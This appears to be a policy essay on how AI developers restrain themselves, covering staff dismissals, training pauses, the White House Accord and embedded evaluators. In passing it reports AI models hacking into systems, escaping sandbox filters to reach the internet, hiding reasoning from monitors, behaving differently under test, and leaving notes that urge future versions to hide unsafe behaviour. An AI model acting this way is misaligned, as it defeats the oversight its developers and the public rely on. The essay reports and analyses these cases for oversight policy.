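The public may never learn of a danger. In May 2026, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test of its hacking ability. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed this only in September, after The Wall Street Journal inquired. Nobody outside could react for those four months. Contracts can also keep people quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI's standard exit papers barred departing staff from criticising the company. Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024) reports that OpenAI apologised,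 dropped the clause and released former employees from it, except where it bound both sides.

Bad news may also do little to make a developer more careful. When worried researchers resign, the company loses the people most likely to object the next time. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI продовжує трясти* recounts that in 2024 Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's team for controlling future very capable systems, wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Leike and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic, although he said that a lack of support for safety research was not his reason.

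Such moves may still help the industry. Amodei says he asks new employees who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Skilled researchers are scarce enough to make the idea plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly his own account. The safety framework is one practice that did spread. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and other leading developers followed, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

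### What staff and the public have asked for

In July 2026 more than 1,100 AI workers signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. NBC News reported that top scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic were asking the US government for tools to pace AI development (cited in The AI Daily Brief, 2026). Both companies endorsed the letter. Endorsing it would have been harder if their staff had demanded a pause at their own company. A government limit would also slow their rivals, so the letter put little direct pressure on either employer. But it may have made it easier for Amodei and Altman to take a similar line in September.

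By November some employees wanted the companies to go much further and stop training new models, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Others thought that researchers could solve the models' problems. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people about the companies' unreleased models, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. They described models that hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, and tests in which staff sometimes could not keep control. Some employees also feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI answered that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold models back even if that put it at a disadvantage.

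Six days after the Axios report, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model. The report can't have caused the delay, because Business Today's summary of the report already mentions a delay. Anthropic had evidently decided earlier, perhaps after its staff raised the same worries in private.

The public knows less than the staff and acts mainly through politicians. Berkowitz describes legislators who realised, shortly before the November elections, that they could win votes by cracking down on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. A threat like that gives companies a reason to offer milder limits themselves. After the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the worried employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the next year.

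But these threats matter only if politicians can carry them out. President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would let the companies police themselves, according to a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva (2026). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon, which would make the threat of new restrictions more serious.

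### The October dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its inquiry. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he writes that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He says that talking to METR was his job, and he believes the real reason for his dismissal was his months of warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

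Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking and denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. His work included a joint effort with other companies to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it (Boston 25 News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

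The three published that letter on 8 October and addressed it to OpenAI's safety bodies. They urged the company to keep working with outside evaluators and warned that the dismissals had discouraged former colleagues from speaking openly. Balesni added that some feared searches of their personal phones.

OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. Its research leaders say that a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They deny that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns and say that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising them. They agree with the letter that monitoring is important, and say that OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside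 assessors. They give no details of the alleged violations because, they say, OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

Outsiders cannot settle which account is right. The researchers can report what their managers told them, but not what the managers were thinking, and OpenAI's statement does not identify a document or a conversation. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company may punish a real breach more harshly when a critic commits it. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, one of them from the team Leike helped to lead. Those dismissals could mean that the company is strict about leaks, or that it uses them as a pretext, as Wang suspects.

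Other employees have reason to be cautious whichever account is true. Those who don't know which conversation with METR led to Korbak losing his job will probably avoid such conversations altogether. OpenAI could reassure them, without discussing the three cases, by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell outside evaluators.

Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. There was little sign of this by late October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, disclosed new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. They had found these weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, so the disclosure gives little indication of how much access they would get in future.

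### Legal protection for people who report risks

California's SB 53 forbids large frontier developers to punish employees for reporting serious dangers if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies when they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company who have authority over them or the power to deal with the problem. The developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

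The act would not clearly have protected the three OpenAI researchers. It doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR among the people to whom staff may report, and a warning that AI reasoning is becoming harder to monitor might be too general to count as a specific danger. An engineer outside the safety teams may be the first to notice a fault, but would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of suspected law-breaking, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

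US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025, which would protect people nationwide who report AI security weaknesses or violations. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law also includes whistleblower protection, along with civil penalties for companies that make false statements, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Such laws make reporting less risky, but they do not oblige a developer to act on what is reported.

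### What the companies held back

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's first pause, which followed the July break-in and affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Anthropic had a similar pause after three incidents involving its own models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped outside tests of unreleased models' hacking ability and briefly stopped its own tests. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that the company also halted some training of unreleased models for several weeks.

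The table compares OpenAI's measures with those Anthropic announced on 30 November. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model gains its basic abilities from a large amount of data.

| Measure | How long | What continued | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks; its largest run restarted on 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests, other research, work on products | Delays to research; extra monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers |
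| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October | Break-out tests with AI agents; customer services, which run on separate systems | A "competitive cost", in OpenAI's description |
| OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September; GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days later | Development of the next version | One release |
| Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller research projects, sales of existing models | A "substantial" delay, in Amodei's description |
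| Anthropic introduced a waiting period before a new model may help to improve later ones | 14 days after each model that advances the frontier | Safety and security work with the new model, all research with older ones | Two weeks of whatever extra speed the new model would bring |

None of these measures stopped all of a company's work on more capable AI. Researchers often test ideas in small training runs before using them in large ones, so pausing the large runs delays the results more than the discoveries. According to UA.News, Amodei admits in a note to his essay that small-scale research will make up for some, but by no means all, of Anthropic's six weeks.

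Even so, six weeks is a serious delay in this race. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's reasoning that leading American developers are usually a few months apart at most, and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay could use up half of it. The company has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to working on safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. They have helped to fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If they stay in their new jobs after January, that may slow the company more than the delay itself.

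The waiting period is much milder, because researchers can go on using the previous model. If the new model would let them work 10% faster, they would lose about a day and a half of progress over 14 days. They would lose six to nine days over the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for a law. The loss grows if each new model helps more than the last, which is the situation he wants to slow down. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* describes the short period as a sign of the commercial pressure on Anthropic. Amodei says that he may lengthen it, and that even a limited wait stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

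OpenAI's withheld release is the clearest case of staff changing a decision. KTVU reports that the company halted GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, and that it had to weigh the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour. The researchers achieved this without resigning or publishing a letter. But OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers only days before or after the halt, so the company may listen to some warnings and discourage others.

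The longest and earliest delay came when Anthropic had no customers to lose. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the new technology was.

### Did the pauses make anything safer?

OpenAI offers some evidence that they did. It slowed work on GPT-6 Astra in August because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier developer had slowed a model for that reason before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test based on the Hugging Face break-in. Models faced very hard hacking tasks and could try to attack the surrounding security systems instead. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI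 ran the test itself, and it credits the improvement to several long-running projects, so the delay may have contributed only a little. Astra may also have recognised that it was being tested.

The September incident is less encouraging, because it happened after OpenAI had tightened its controls. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that an internal model trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog exploited a gap in the network's filters to consult a chatbot outside the company. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, but it continued for about another two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had told its teams to pause any activity that triggered a top-priority alert unless they could rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.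 If this alert was top-priority, the new rule failed within five weeks.

During the 11-day pause that followed, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet. The company concluded that the agents had found no easy route out that would also hide them from its monitors, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed what it found and resumed training, but admits that future models may find other gaps.

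### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contained a firm rule that the company would stop training if a model reached a certain level of capability, unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the new version replaces this rule with more flexible responses. A board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance. An executive told TIME that one-sided commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

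That reasoning is partly sound, because less careful developers may build very capable AI first if the most careful one stops. But in Gan's model, one developer's restraint still achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring. Another defence is that safety frameworks were meant mainly to let companies try out safeguards that governments could later require of everyone, rather than to bring about voluntary pauses, and that a company has to be free to revise an experiment. But people who read the policy as a promise, including some who may have joined Anthropic because of it, could not know that it would last only until rivals pulled ahead.

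This was not the first change. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level, and Obsolete reported that the company had not met the promise in its original form. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was out of date and that it had changed the system in October 2024. It had documented the change, but only in a marked-up file linked from the page that lists the policy's versions.

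Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is weaker than the old rule, because outsiders can check whether a model has passed a published test but not what Anthropic's leaders believe. But Anthropic paused some training within months of dropping the pledge, and then delayed its next model. So it can show restraint without a binding promise, although it now decides for itself when to start and stop.

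### What makes a promise hold

Promises about releases are the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a model is on sale. Only insiders can see whether training has begun or whether researchers are using a new model during its 14-day wait, so staff matter most for checking these promises, and their fear of speaking does the most damage here. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can trust each other to hold back only if they can detect cheating soon enough or the danger is high. An embedded evaluator could help, but even an inquiry with the company's cooperation leaves gaps. For example, METR and Redwood said they had not verified OpenAI's repairs to the weaknesses they had found.

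There also has to be a penalty for breaking or withdrawing a promise. None of these measures carries a fine, so the penalty is a loss of trust, and Anthropic does not seem to have lost much. Nine months after dropping its pledge, it raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record. Investors may not have known about the change, or may have welcomed it.

The conduct of rivals probably matters most. Anthropic gave it as a reason for dropping the pledge, and OpenAI made its September promise on the same day as Anthropic. Altman wrote two days later that companies should not wait for a law, as The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports. He said OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an argument that a training run is safe enough, before any reinforcement learning run it expects to make a model much more capable. But he wrote that pacing does not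 mean stopping. By the end of November both companies were asking for common rules, Anthropic through a law and OpenAI through shared standards.

### The charge that restraint is publicity

Critics suspect that the companies talk about slowing down for their own benefit. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", in which a leading company shapes its industry's rules to keep competitors out. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, reports that Sacks has also mocked Amodei for wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. On the night of the September essay, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their appeal was just a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman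 Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, points out that Altman himself runs one of the companies he is worried about.

The critics gained some support in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. An Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise the text, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture. He argues that real capture takes years and happens mostly in private, whereas the debate on AI is public and most people are wary of the industry.

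Anthropic's six-week delay is a partial answer to Sacks's dare, because the company delayed without a law requiring it. It is less clear whether the company made a sacrifice. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, which suggests investors did not see the delay as a disaster. But the rise is weak evidence, because Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier, its share price had been moving sharply, and it published a notable result in cryptography the same day.

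A company can want publicity and still be careful. Publicity may even help, because a promise made in front of employees, investors and Congress is more embarrassing to break. The delay will be easier to judge in January. Amodei has said he will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security. But he has left that judgement to Anthropic, and OpenAI already has a stronger, unreleased model.

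## Outside auditors and evaluators inside the companies

When only the developer judges whether it is careful enough, outsiders have to take its word. An external evaluator can check its judgment if the evaluator sees enough of the company's work and can report to someone with the power to act. In the autumn of 2026 the leading American developers promised to work with such evaluators, but they have not settled how much the evaluators may see and publish, or who should pay them.

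### Three kinds of check

An evaluator can test a model, audit a safeguard or work inside the company.

| | Testing a model | Auditing a safeguard | Working inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator sees | The model's answers and actions, usually shortly before release | Monitoring systems, security controls and records of alarms | Code, training data, unreleased models, records of internal use, and staff |
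| What it can conclude | The model has at least these abilities, or misbehaved in these tests | A particular control works, or fails, as tested | How training shaped the model, and whether staff follow the company's rules |
| Who gets the report | The developer, which may publish a summary | Managers and, under the White House Accord, a committee of the board | The developer, then the public once the developer has removed confidential material |
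| Who can act on it | The managers who decide on release | Managers and the board | Managers and the board, and politicians if the report is public |

A test can show that a model is dangerous but seldom that it is safe. If a model fails to plan a break-in, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have asked in the wrong way. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three more reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. A model may notice that it is being tested. The worst failures may happen during internal deployment, long before release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

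Audits can find faults that no test of a model would reveal. In OpenAI's September incident, for example, staff had expected the misbehaving agent to stop automatically when the alarm went off, but it didn't, and it ran for hours more. An auditor who set off a false alarm and timed the response might have found this fault beforehand.

But an auditor who looks at only one control can miss activities that the control doesn't cover. OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning could have passed an audit before the July break-in, even though it did not cover the hacking tests. An evaluator inside the company is more likely to notice such a gap.

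### The White House Accord and its deadlines

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is mainly about audits. The National Law Review describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. The accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways.
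2. An internal team checks whether these controls work and whether the company is fixing the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls, monitoring and detection again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

Banks and other large companies have similar arrangements, so that managers are not the only judges of their own controls. The fourth layer may be the most useful, because a manager who wants to release a model on time has more reason to play down an auditor's warning than a director who doesn't run the project.

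The accord leaves out most of the details that would make an audit demanding. It doesn't specify who counts as independent, what qualifications auditors need, how they should test, whether anybody must publish the results, or what the board committee should do about a serious problem. It sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, although it suggests that lawmakers might later make the four steps law. In Gan's model, the audits do not slow the race, so their value depends on the faults they uncover.

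President Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, five days after the signing. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it has a working group on carrying out the accord. It met the six companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates the White House announced afterwards.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
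|---|---|
| By 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| By 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check. This could be useful if they help write the standards, but they would then be less independent when they later judge compliance. A company can also meet the December deadline by signing a contract, however little access it gives the auditors.

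The government's role is still vague. Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify and enforce compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Clayton said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. But breaking a voluntary accord is not in itself illegal. The task force's 120-day term began in mid-October, so it will end about two weeks after the January deadline unless the president extends it.

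Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI) accepted the same dates as OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic had already made arrangements with outside evaluators, and these arrangements are the best evidence so far of how such work goes.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR saw test scores for unreleased models and the company's internal estimates, and interviewed researchers. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the work took 11 weeks and covered three models that finished training between July and October. By contrast, the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had only six days at OpenAI.

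METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. Staff who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and an engineer can write code much faster without the whole company advancing at the same rate. An outsider who had only the staff's impressions, or only the scores of public models, could have badly misjudged the speed of progress.

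Access also let METR check what Anthropic had told the public in its August report on the risks of its models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version that METR read. The public report stated that AI had not yet made research twice as fast, while the private version gave a best estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it concealed how close the company was to doubling its research speed.

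The public cannot repeat this check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had removed material and describe which conclusions depended on it, which let readers see how much they had to take on trust.

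Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the missing details would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR is worried about (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post). This difficulty is real, though it is also convenient for a company with trade secrets to protect. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation without publishing anything. That would be worth doing because METR notes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

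It's hard to tell whether the assessment made Anthropic more careful. Twenty-five days after METR published, the company announced its six-week delay and 14-day waiting period. But McCandlish promised new safety and security measures on the day of publication, so Anthropic was already planning some response by then. METR's questions over the previous weeks may have contributed to that response. Outside the company, the report led to calls for new rules on using AI to build stronger AI, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

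### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations that would work with its internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI links the programme to the accord, so the agreements may also count towards the December deadline. The table draws on the organisations' own announcements and on OpenAI's terms as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

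| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo may interview |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its monitors missed; later, assess the monitors | One training run in the first phase |
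| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings to find faults during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

In September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". The pilot gives them some of what employees have, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list gets in touch, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before any substantial conversation. After the October dismissals, few unlisted employees are likely to contact Apollo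 under that rule.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI may in many cases approve the individual members of the assessors' teams. It also points to a footnote in which OpenAI admits that METR's work will be narrower than METR had proposed in October. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Some limits on access are reasonable, because each person who can copy an unreleased model or read the company's messages is another person a thief might steal them from. The headings of OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* show that its published protocols also provide for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Mowshowitz is glad that the programme exists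 and thinks OpenAI picked good partners, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Evaluators are much smaller than the companies they examine. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024, according to a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. The $71 million is less than Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in an average day in the third quarter of 2026.

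One way to close the gap is for the companies to pay. Anthropic is paying Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and Faculty's employees will work inside Anthropic and test its safeguards. Anthropic says it is funding them directly because the work is urgent, but that in the long run the money should come from a common pool or from governments. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked whether an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report would lose business.

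METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry, which removes one conflict of interest. But an unpaid evaluator can still have a reason to soften its criticism, because it depends on the company for access. If OpenAI does not invite METR back, METR loses the chance to do its most important work.

The developer usually chooses its evaluator too. There are good reasons for this at present, since few organisations have the skills and a company will show more to people it trusts. But it may also prefer evaluators who ask easier questions. Developers and evaluators can also become close. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

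The evaluators have bargained hardest over publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its two planned reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain its own limits "meta-transparency". Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to repair faults before assessors make them public. Software companies have long asked for the same thing, since describing an open security hole helps attackers. An evaluator needs a fixed limit on that time, or the developer can use it to delay bad news.

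### Pollution audits in Gujarat

How much does it matter who pays and chooses the auditor? The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator, which required factories to have their emissions audited every year. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee. The economists took 473 factories and moved a random half of them to a different system for two years:

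- The economists assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings lay just below the limit, which suggests that auditors chose convenient numbers rather than making random mistakes. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

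So better audits changed the firms' behaviour as well as the reports. But because the economists introduced the changes to auditing together, they could not say exactly how much each one contributed.

The same problem appears in credit ratings, even though the rating agencies have a reputation to lose. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors once paid for these ratings, but Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher on average than Standard & Poor's. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

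The harm can stay hidden for years. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The fees that borrowers paid for ratings were not the only cause, since the housing crash and faulty models explain some of the downgrades.

### How much of this applies to AI

A common fund would be fairly easy to copy. Each developer could pay a levy based on its spending on computing, and an independent body could hire the evaluators. A levy of 0.1% of Anthropic's third-quarter spending would raise nearly $10 million, more than two-thirds of what METR received in 2024. A second team could also repeat the checks if developers gave it the same access as the first.

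Random assignment would do less here than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of factories and many auditors who could do the same job. There are only six signatories and a few qualified evaluators. A randomly assigned evaluator might also lack the skills for the job, and the developer would have to show its secrets to people it had not vetted. Regular rotation would be more practical, though each new evaluator would need weeks to learn how the company works.

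Two other differences matter more. Gujarat's auditors compared a reading with a legal limit, but nobody has set a limit for how often a model may deceive its developer. Gujarat's regulator could also punish a factory, so an honest report had consequences, whereas under the accord the report goes to a committee that may do nothing.

California has begun to address who is qualified to audit AI companies. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both. The idea for the framework comes from Fathom, a policy organisation that proposed in 2025 that governments license private bodies to check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom also helped draft a federal bill with a similar provision. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman,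 told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could come to depend on the companies for income and start "rubber-stamping stuff".

If the state can withdraw a verifier's licence, the verifier has something to lose by approving careless work. But verifiers would still have a reason to be lenient if developers could choose among them and pay the one they picked. American credit rating agencies had this problem even though they were officially recognised. The state would need to repeat some of the verifiers' checks, as the engineers did in Gujarat, and would need its own experts and access to do so.

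### When the model knows about the inspection

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that research by Apollo and OpenAI showed models may behave differently when they know someone is testing them. The article also describes an OpenAI finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Even an honest and well-paid evaluator could therefore draw the wrong conclusion from test results.

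Apollo's work at OpenAI tries to get round this by using several kinds of evidence. Six of its staff will spend four months checking four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subversion, which means secretly working against their developers' controls.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did plan it, its written reasoning would give it away.

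Only the second claim depends entirely on tests that a model might recognise. Apollo can check the first by looking at which actions earned rewards, and the third by looking at records of ordinary work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. The fourth matters because monitors that read a model's reasoning are of little use if the model learns to leave its plans out of it.

This makes the extent of access very important, and by early December Apollo and OpenAI were arguing about it in public. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, accused OpenAI of limiting the evaluation to one part of one model's training. If he is right, Apollo could examine the rewards in that part but would learn little about how models behave in internal use. Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo to report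 that it could not reach a conclusion.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the evaluators' access, which was only the initial level. He said they have access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including its transcripts and monitors, and can talk to staff and request more access. He was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence the decision while talks were continuing. Neither man has named a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell how large the disagreement is.

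Apollo was at least able to complain in public, which an ordinary contractor might not have dared to do, but it cannot make OpenAI widen the access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that such programmes might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. An evaluator that depends on the developer's consent can publicise a refusal or withdraw, but it can demand the records only if its contract or the law gives it that right.

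## Legal duties to assess, report and disclose

A law can entitle outsiders to information that a developer could otherwise withhold. European Union officials can already order a frontier developer to hand over documents, and can test its model themselves if the answers are inadequate. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large developers to publish how they manage risks and to report serious incidents. All four laws let a developer train and release a model without prior permission. Some bills in the US Congress would change that. The existing laws rely on developers to examine their own risks and tell the authorities what they find, and on the threat of penalties to deter them from failing to do so.

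### One developer under four laws

Anthropic is a good example because its revenue is public and it is large enough to be covered by all four laws. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already apply to it. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

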